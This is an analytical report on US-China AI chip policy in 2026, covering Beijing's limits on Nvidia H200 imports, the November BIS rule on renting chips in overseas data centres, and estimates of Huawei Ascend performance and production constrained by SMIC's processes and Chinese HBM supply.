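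However, fear of being cut off would be a reason to stock up, since Washington can't easily take back a chip already running in a Chinese data centre. Beijing instead left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Officials seem to have worried less about a sudden interruption than about Chinese developers continuing to write for Nvidia's software and never moving to Huawei's Ascend. That worry is very close to wanting to protect Huawei's customer base.

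Reuters attributed Beijing's limits to concern about dependence. Fear of tampering, meaning that the chips carried some hidden way to spy on users or shut the hardware down, seems a less likely reason, because Beijing let Tencent and ByteDance install 10,000 each, and both run some of the country's largest online services. The sales route could still give officials grounds for suspicion, since every H200 passes through American territory and an American laboratory on its way to China. Storage in Hong Kong would also keep the chips at some distance from mainland networks.

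Beijing did most of this to protect domestic suppliers, and partly because it feared dependence. Lee's two camps were arguing throughout, so the policy may also be a compromise that no single motive explains.

The timing also counts against the self-reliance explanation. In August, about a month before Xi flew to Washington, Chinese officials allowed the first sizeable deliveries of American chips of the year. If growing confidence had made Beijing less interested in those chips, its officials should have been at least as strict then as in the spring. They may have meant the deliveries partly as a friendly gesture before the visit, but the rise in server prices suggests that they were also responding to a shortage of compute.

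The H200 episode suggests a simple reason for Xi not to ask for more of those chips in September. His government already had permission to import up to a million and was using about 2 per cent of that allowance. This reason does not apply to Blackwell chips, chipmaking tools or separate high-bandwidth memory, which Beijing had no such permission to buy.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

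Until November 2026, American export rules restricted selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but not renting out their use. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore use them in data centres in Malaysia or Thailand, and Chinese developers trained models this way.

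On 16 November, BIS released an interim final rule to restrict the practice. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and this one took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on physical shipments.

It was unusual for the Treasury and the National Security Council to write such a rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and had failed to stop Chinese companies from using overseas data centres, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access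 to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026). Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that worked with Nvidia. *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (CBS News, 2026) described divisions within Trump's Cabinet over how to respond.

#### Whom it covers

The rule requires a company to get a licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They include, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

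"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure BIS also applies to single chips. About 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 each would reach this threshold. ByteDance alone received around 10,000 H200s in August, so a large AI developer would pass the threshold quickly.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the rule blocks some obvious workarounds. An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance workloads. It also can't buy chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company without a licence, because the rule covers changes of use. Operators that already provide Chinese companies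 with enough computing power to reach the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

The separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies whether or not a data centre has Chinese customers. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report the transaction.

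BIS already told manufacturers outside China to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. A less noticed part of the rule now gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is not on an approved list, depending on where the designer or its parent has its headquarters. This could make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad, leaving them more reliant on factories in China.

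#### What it leaves open

Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's reporting in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online retailers and social media companies run, which the Commerce Department considers less of a security threat. This exemption helps companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, whose recommendation systems need a great deal of computing power. But BIS will have to distinguish these systems from AI training, even though both may run on the same kind of chip. An operator in Malaysia may prefer to turn away a Chinese customer rather than risk misjudging how the chips are used.

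### Beijing's reply and the meeting in Shenzhen

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 17 November. He accused the United States of abusing export controls, promised necessary measures and said of the rule, "It runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides." The Commerce Ministry went further and threatened countermeasures if the two governments did not resolve the matter.

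Guo's "consensus" probably refers to an unwritten understanding between the two governments. Bloomberg described it as Washington holding off on new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. Paul Triolo gave DigiChina a similar account in May, saying that each side had pledged at Busan to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation. He thought the leaders should have reaffirmed the pledge in Beijing that month and said they apparently had not. American officials, meanwhile, were complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each government could therefore accuse the other of breaking its promise, and nobody outside the talks could check the exact terms.

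After Busan, Beijing suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so Chinese officials went into the Shenzhen meeting able to retaliate simply by letting it expire.

Xi nevertheless made a special effort to be friendly. He greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, breaking with nearly five decades of practice, according to China Money Network. After an afternoon of talks the next day, the two leaders stayed for an unplanned meal, which delayed a meeting with Vladimir Putin. Bessent and Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new rule, sat beside Trump.

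The meeting settled very little about chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained. According to the Chinese readout, the leaders promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The initial readouts still gave no starting date for the tariff cuts announced in September.

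Trump seemed to distinguish between the most sophisticated chips, which he would keep restricting, and less advanced American products, which China could keep buying. But two days earlier, Kress had said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the main product in the less advanced category.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, the Natixis economist, thought Xi's warmth was meant to limit further controls, and that halting them was very important for China. She believed officials in Beijing blamed the November rule on divisions inside the administration, which would make Trump himself their best hope. She advised Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with friendlier American officials before the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected the pressure to grow when the new Congress took office in January, because Democrats were signalling that they would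 push for strict controls on high-end AI chips.

Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but warned against "excessive illusions" that summits could change Washington's choice to compete with China.

The trade truce expires on 10 January, BIS accepts comments on the rule until 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies need licences by mid-February. If Beijing wants the rule softened, the truce negotiations are the natural place to ask.

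### Refusing chips at home and renting them abroad

Beijing's protest over the November rule seems to contradict the idea of chip self-reliance, because a country with enough good chips of its own should not mind much if its companies can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

However, the protest alone proves little about how much China needs American chips. Guo complained that Washington had gone back on an understanding, and any government might do so even over a small practical loss. Beijing would also have reason to resist the principle that American officials may decide whom a data centre in Malaysia can serve. Garcia Herrero's view bears more directly on need, but she is an outside economist judging China's interests, and she was talking about new controls in general. Beijing also responded to the rule with threats and a warm welcome for Trump rather than immediate retaliation.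 The rule may not have hurt much, or Chinese officials may have thought they had a better chance of changing it by staying on good terms with Trump.

A state can refuse American chips at home and still value renting them abroad without contradiction. If Alibaba trains a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it gets the compute, and Huawei could still supply the chips for mainland data centres. Renting abroad also does not expose mainland infrastructure to tampering. The handling of the H200 fits this policy, since regulators would let companies own American chips but wanted most of them in Hong Kong.

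Renting American chips is riskier than owning them because Washington can end rentals quickly, while a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after the rules change. The November rule supports the warning by China's security hawks that American compute was only a stopgap. It may well push Chinese companies towards domestic chips more effectively than the NDRC's guidance did.

The protest counts against a strong version of the self-reliance explanation, in which Chinese chips had already replaced American ones. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which Beijing was confident that China could manage under the controls in force on 24 September. But those controls still left Chinese companies largely free to rent Nvidia's best chips overseas. Beijing could have been calm at the summit as much because of data centres in Malaysia as because of Huawei's factories, and Xi's negotiators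 would have behaved the same way in either case.

Beijing's response to the November rule should make it easier to tell whether its confidence came more from domestic chips or from rented compute. If domestic chips were the main source, Chinese negotiators will probably stop raising the rule after a few more complaints, and the NDRC will probably keep refusing large imports of the H200. If rented compute mattered more, the negotiators will probably use Miami or the truce talks to press for changes to the rule. They might also try to replace the lost capacity with the 600,000 chips sitting in Hong Kong, although Nvidia would probably have to resume sales first.

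## How good Chinese AI chips are and how they are made

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H200s that Beijing was keeping out of the country. A week before the summit, Huawei promised a chip twice as fast for early 2027. Chinese leaders could have been confident about their chip industry's future even though its current chips were well behind.

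Huawei designs these chips, and the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most of the current ones. SMIC is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies to sell. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses Huawei as a proxy for the Chinese industry because it has the largest market share of any Chinese designer. Cambricon is Huawei's best-known local rival, and Baidu and Alibaba also design chips. These companies compete with Huawei for scarce Chinese memory, so they probably face many of the same limits.

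### The Ascend 950 compared with Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei built the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage when an AI model processes a prompt, and began mass production in early 2026. The 950DT has faster memory, which suits decode, the stage when the model generates its answer piece by piece. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so the 950PR was the newest Ascend in established mass production when Xi visited Washington in September.

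Chip designers state speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of calculations a second. The speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. The table gives speeds for 8-bit numbers (FP8) because all four chips can handle them. The Ascend figures come from Huawei, via Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI, and the Nvidia figures come mostly from Nvidia. The B300 was Nvidia's best widely available chip for most of 2026, although its successor, Rubin, was due in the second half of the year.

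| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 4.5 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Power | 600 W, for a slightly slower version | no firm figure | 700 W | 1,100–1,400 W, depending on the system |

The 950DT comes close to the H200 on memory but is only half as fast. It scores about 8,000 on total processing performance, the measure BIS uses, while the H200 scores about 15,800. The January rule's limit is 21,000. Each H200 the NDRC turned away would have provided as much computing power as roughly two of Huawei's best chips.

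The comparison with the B300 depends on what a customer needs. At 4-bit precision (FP4), which Nvidia has put a lot of effort into, the B300 is almost seven times as fast as either Ascend. But decode depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. If a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Why the published figures flatter Huawei

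Published speeds are theoretical maximums, and companies have some freedom in how they calculate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's original Ascend 910, from 2019, with the 910B, from 2022. Huawei's stated speed had risen from 320 to 400 trillion calculations a second. CSET attributed half of the increase to a faster clock, a quarter to an extra calculating unit in each core, and a quarter to Huawei counting operations that it had left out before.

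The 910B also had fewer working cores than the original 910 (20 to 25, compared with 30 to 32). TSMC made the original, but American controls forced Huawei to move production to SMIC. CSET thought that SMIC either could not make chips with all their cores intact or had so little capacity that Huawei chose a smaller design.

Chips also run slower in practice than in theory. In theory, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, has nearly 80 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* cites reports from China that it reaches about 60 per cent of the H100's speed when running trained models, and adds that training is harder for it. Some of the shortfall is due to Huawei's less mature software.

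The 950PR has a similar problem. Huawei sells it on a card called the Atlas 350, which it advertised as having 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20. TrendForce relayed a smaller gain in actual use, saying the card generates images and other media up to 60 per cent faster. The H20 can read its memory nearly three times as fast as the Atlas 350, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. The Atlas 350 also draws 600 watts, 200 more than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware.

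### Linking many weak chips together

Huawei's answer to slow chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips in one rack. At 16-bit precision, the Huawei system reaches about 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 per chip, and the Nvidia rack about 180. CloudMatrix uses 3.9 times as much power, according to TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip*. A Huawei system just large enough to match the Nvidia rack would need:

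$$\frac{180}{0.78}\approx 230\ \text{chips}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{230}{384}\times 3.9\approx 2.3\ \text{times the power}$$

If the Nvidia rack draws 140 kilowatts, the Huawei equivalent would draw about 325, or an extra 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about $130,000 a year, which is small beside the $8.2 million that a full CloudMatrix reportedly costs. A Chinese data centre can afford the extra electricity, but it will have more trouble finding the three chips needed to match each of Nvidia's.

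The comparison is much worse for Huawei at 4-bit precision (FP4), which the 910C does not support. If the 910C does the same work at 16 bits, matching the Nvidia rack takes about 920 chips and more than nine times the power. The Ascend 950 does better because it supports FP4, but Huawei would still need 486 of them to match a rack of 72 B300s.

#### How the links work, and where they slow down

Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results and do no useful work while they wait for data. Huawei links thousands of chips with optical cables and its own protocol, UnifiedBus, to form what it calls a SuperPoD, which software can treat as one machine. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a demonstration version with 1,024 Ascend 950s in 16 cabinets. The full design has 8,192 chips. Huawei says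 the protocol cuts the delay on a single link from two microseconds to 0.2.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at full speed at once. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot do this for 8,192 chips, so Huawei arranges them in layers. It puts 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod, then joins eight pods through another set of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises about one terabyte a second in each direction per chip, which is how fast a chip can put data into the network. The rate between distant chips could be much lower.

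Data also slows down when it leaves an Nvidia rack, to about a ninth of its speed inside. Both companies therefore rely on software to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei's software is less mature and has a larger system to manage. Some models suit Huawei's system well. For example, a mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so engineers can spread the parts over many chips that exchange small messages. Huawei has not published how much data can cross from one half of a SuperPoD to the other, which would help outsiders judge how well it handles work that suits it less. Its system also has more chips, switches and optical parts that can fail.

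Huawei has since scaled down its plans for the next system, from 15,488 linked Ascend 960s to 4,096 in the version it announced in September. An expert quoted in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese report, saw this as a sign of limited production capacity and scarce high-bandwidth memory. Huawei may also have decided that a smaller system would work better, since the new version uses a different optical design with far fewer separate parts.

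### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

The wavelength of light limits how close together a machine can print two lines. Engineers estimate the smallest pitch, the distance from one line to the next, as

$$\text{pitch}\approx 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. For the best DUV machines, λ is 193 nanometres, NA is 1.35 and k₁ can get down to about 0.28, which gives a pitch of about 80 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and its machines can print lines about 30 nanometres apart in one exposure.

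SMIC's most advanced chips have wires 32.5 nanometres apart. Halving the DUV limit gets to about 40 nanometres, which is still too coarse, so SMIC has to divide the pitch by four. It does this with self-aligned quadruple patterning. 虎嗅网's *从麒麟9030看中国半导体的“非EUV生存法则* (2026), a Chinese summary of a laboratory analysis, gives the measurements for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

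1. A DUV machine prints parallel lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the lines with a thin film and etch most of it away, leaving only a narrow wall on each side of every line.
3. A chemical step removes the original lines. Each one leaves two walls behind, so the pitch is now 64 nanometres.
4. SMIC repeats the process with these walls as the new lines and reaches 32 nanometres.
5. The DUV machine then makes further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

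Most of the extra work is coating, etching and cleaning, so SMIC needs more machines for these tasks as well as more time on its DUV machines. Each step can also introduce errors. If the film is slightly too thick, the lines end up unevenly spaced, and a badly aligned cut can break a wire. Small losses add up. If each extra step ruined 0.5 per cent of the chips, for example, 40 extra steps would ruin about 18 per cent.

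Defects reduce yield most for large chips, because each chip is more likely to contain one. A common approximation for yield is $Y=e^{-DA}$, where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

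This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has less silicon for computing than the chip it replaced, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. These figures show why Huawei would accept smaller dies as it came to depend more on SMIC, but they are not estimates of SMIC's actual yield.

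### What laboratories found inside Huawei's chips

The best recent evidence about SMIC comes from teardowns of the Kirin 9030, the processor in a Huawei phone. In a teardown, engineers cut through a chip and measure its structures under an electron microscope. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the manufacturing process as N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7-nanometre class. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, also identified it as N+3 in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*.

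SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026). That is slightly denser than TSMC's N6 process, even though N6 uses EUV machines for several layers and SMIC has none. It is about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia chose for Rubin.

The comparison with Intel in these headlines is misleading, as Ahmad and Wagner themselves say. SMIC's tightest wires are about 10 per cent closer together than those in Intel's newest laptop chips. But Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, which left more room on the front and let it use wider spacing that is easier to make. Intel's process is still denser overall and far more efficient.

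The teardown also shows the drawbacks of SMIC's process. According to 虎嗅网, quadruple patterning left the trenches for the finest wires with sloping sides and a build-up of lining material at the bottom. The Kirin's fastest core does about as much work per clock cycle as a 2021 design from Arm. Apple's small, low-power cores outperform it by 20 per cent and use about 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Poor efficiency is a bigger problem in a data centre than in a phone, because thousands of chips draw power all day.

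#### What a teardown can and cannot prove

A teardown of a phone that anyone can buy is good evidence that SMIC has a working N+3 process, because it is hard to fake and two firms reached the same conclusion. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also reconstructs the masks for each layer, which helps analysts estimate how many steps SMIC needs and what they might cost.

But nobody can tell from a working chip how many others SMIC threw away, how many it can make in a month, whether it earns money on them, or who made or repaired the machines. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" with N+3, but he based that judgement on the tight wiring, not on measured yields. Epoch AI says that the Ascend 950 also uses N+3, but success with a small phone processor like the Kirin is weaker evidence about dies several times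 as large.

A teardown can, however, show where a chip's parts came from. One teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024, Huawei evaded the controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The chip behind Huawei's success in 2025 therefore relied substantially on foreign factories. The 950 is less impressive in some respects but better evidence of self-reliance, because Huawei depends much more on Chinese suppliers to make it.

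#### Stacking one die on another

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has 54 per cent more transistors per unit area and uses 41 per cent less power.

A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip gives reason for caution about LogicFolding. The lower die contains mostly cache (small, fast memory) and input and output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) likens this to AMD's practice of stacking extra cache on a processor. Splitting the calculating circuits between two dies is harder. An Ascend is also much larger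 than a phone chip and gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend until 2030. LogicFolding may have made Chinese leaders more hopeful about the next decade, but it did not improve the AI chips they had in September 2026.

### Memory, tools and EUV

#### High-bandwidth memory

The 910C can read its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second, twice as fast as the newer 950PR. American export controls are probably why the newer chip's memory is slower. Huawei built the 910C with South Korean HBM, much of it from a stockpile that Chinese companies had gathered before the controls took effect. It used memory of its own design in the 950PR.

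Huawei and much of the technology press call this new memory HBM, but Epoch AI suspects it is closer to the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. Its bandwidth is low, and in a photograph said to show the chip, it sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks it could also be a custom design between the two. Huawei has given few details about how its suppliers make the memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

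The 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, which requires real HBM of a fairly recent generation. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, are in the early stages of mass-producing HBM, and Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM about two generations behind the best. CXMT is stronger in ordinary memory, and the SemiAnalysis teardown found its chips in a version of Huawei's flagship phone. To make HBM, CXMT has to stack memory chips and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack.

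#### Chipmaking tools

SMIC developed N+3 with machines it bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones, according to 3DTested. Quadruple patterning makes SMIC more dependent on this equipment because every wafer spends longer in it. That may be one reason Beijing objected so strongly to the MATCH Act's limits on servicing.

SMIC has licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, according to 虎嗅网. Chinese toolmakers are also moving into hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies by their copper contacts. Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026. But Chinese companies still buy many of these tools abroad, and the export controls don't cover most of them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

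#### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in 2026 that China still relied on DUV while its EUV equipment was in development.

Generating EUV light is a major achievement, but a production machine must also print more than a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, and align each layer to within a few nanometres. It needs a light source that rarely breaks down and extremely smooth mirrors, because ordinary lenses absorb EUV light. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can tighten its DUV processes further. Its next process, N+4, might fit in about 20 per cent more transistors, but it would need quadruple patterning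 on more layers.

### What Huawei promised a week before the summit

On 17 September, Huawei said that it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A year earlier, Huawei had scheduled the 960 for the end of 2027, so the 960DT was now three quarters early. The company expects each generation to be twice as fast as the last. If it succeeds, the 960DT will match the H200's 2 PFLOPS at FP8 less than a year and a half after Trump agreed to sell the H200 to China.

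Epoch AI expects Huawei's 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the improvement over the 950 would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a package with more dies and memory costs more to scrap if one part fails. The 960 also needs faster memory from suppliers that have only just begun making HBM in quantity.

If officials in Beijing compared the chips on this roadmap with those Washington was willing to sell, they could expect Huawei to catch up within months, and asking for more H200s would have seemed pointless. But Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI put the B300's lead over the Ascend 950 at about seven times and expected Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

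## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips. To compare their total compute, Epoch AI counts each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI thinks the figure could be as high as 6 per cent.

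Huawei does not publish production figures. A week before the summit, its rotating chairman, David Wang, said it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers, but AsiaOne noted that he did not say how many chips were in each. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the total from what they know about Chinese factories.

### From wafers to finished chips

An Ascend 950 needs two processor dies, which SMIC makes, and memory to go beside them. Analysts estimate how many chips the supply of each part would allow, and the scarcer part sets the limit. For the processor dies, the calculation is

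$$\text{chips per year}=12\times\frac{W\times N\times Y}{2}\times P$$

where W is the number of wafers SMIC starts each month for Ascends, N is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, Y is the yield, and P is the share of chips that survive packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one unit.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, has the best public figures for SMIC's capacity. The example below combines them with Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many 950DTs (the version of the Ascend 950 with true HBM) Huawei could make from Chinese parts in 2026.

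| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for Ascends | 10,000 | Assumption: a sixth of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for all SMIC's advanced lines |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | Geometry: 400-square-millimetre dies on a 300-millimetre wafer, less those lost at the edge |
| Yield | 35 per cent | Assumption: follows from the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example |
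| Chips that survive packaging | 80 per cent | Assumption by Epoch AI |
| Chinese HBM stacks a year | 2 million | Forecast by Patel and colleagues |
| Huawei's share of those stacks | 75 per cent | Assumption by Epoch AI |
| Stacks per 950DT | 4 | Huawei's documentation, via Epoch AI |

SMIC would produce about 500,000 working dies a month, enough for 250,000 chips. About 200,000 of those would survive packaging, or 2.4 million a year. The memory supply allows far fewer:

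$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000\times 0.75}{4}\times 0.8=300{,}000$$

Huawei could therefore make only 300,000 950DTs, an eighth of what its supply of processor dies would allow. Changing the inputs one at a time shows that the yield matters little at this point.

| Change | Limit set by processor dies | Limit set by memory | 950DTs Huawei could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
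| Yield halves to 17.5 per cent | 1.2 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Yield doubles to 70 per cent | 4.8 million | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Memory supply halves | 2.4 million | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Memory supply doubles | 2.4 million | 600,000 | 600,000 |

SMIC's yield would limit production of the 950DT only if it fell below 5 per cent. Yield matters more for the 950PR because Chinese suppliers can make its simpler kind of memory in quantity. Epoch AI puts production of the 950PR at 750,000 in 2026. To make that many, plus 300,000 of the 950DT, SMIC would need about 4,400 wafers a month at a 35 per cent yield, or 10,000 at 15 per cent.

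The assumption of 10,000 wafers a month is the least certain part of the processor die estimate. It could be too high, because the SemiAnalysis capacity figure covers all SMIC's lines at 7 nanometres and below, while the Ascend 950 probably uses only the newest process, N+3. The same lines also make phone chips and chips for Huawei's rivals. But the assumption could be too low if Huawei's own factories, now being built, add enough capacity. Patel and colleagues thought those factories might together outproduce SMIC by 2026.

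The memory figure is also uncertain, mainly because Chinese production is growing so quickly. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese producer, to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. CXMT would reach the higher rate only in December, so its output for the year would be less than twelve times 30,000. A wafer also takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so the chips of 2026 contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI says that allowing for the gradual increase in production and the five-month lag cuts its estimate by a factor of four. It estimates 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory, a little below the figure in the example.

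Even 240,000 may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own-brand HBM without saying where it came from.

Packaging could limit production more than memory does, but there is less evidence about it. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, and Epoch AI regards it as a Chinese strength. If packaging or processor dies ran short before memory, Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips Chinese memory can support would be upper limits. Chipmaking tools have a less direct effect, by limiting how many wafers SMIC and CXMT can process. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and could still buy some of the equipment it needed for HBM from Japan.

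According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators also seem to have seen memory as the main limit, since in 2025 they asked for looser rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. Patel's team estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei would make in 2025 varied by a factor of four. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 as his central estimate and 800,000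 as a deliberately high one.

| Source | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | 200,000 | none given | Official testimony |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | Model of factories, stockpiles and memory |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000; aggressive case 800,000 | 1 million; aggressive case 2 million | High end of public estimates, then doubled |
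| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chips that each source of memory could support |

Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 suggests that Kessler's estimate was far too low, unless he excluded chips with foreign dies. It supports SemiAnalysis's estimate less than it seems to, because some of Epoch AI's main inputs come from SemiAnalysis. McGuire's central estimate was probably too low as well. He thought SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave almost the same range for 2026, and only for chips with Chinese memory.

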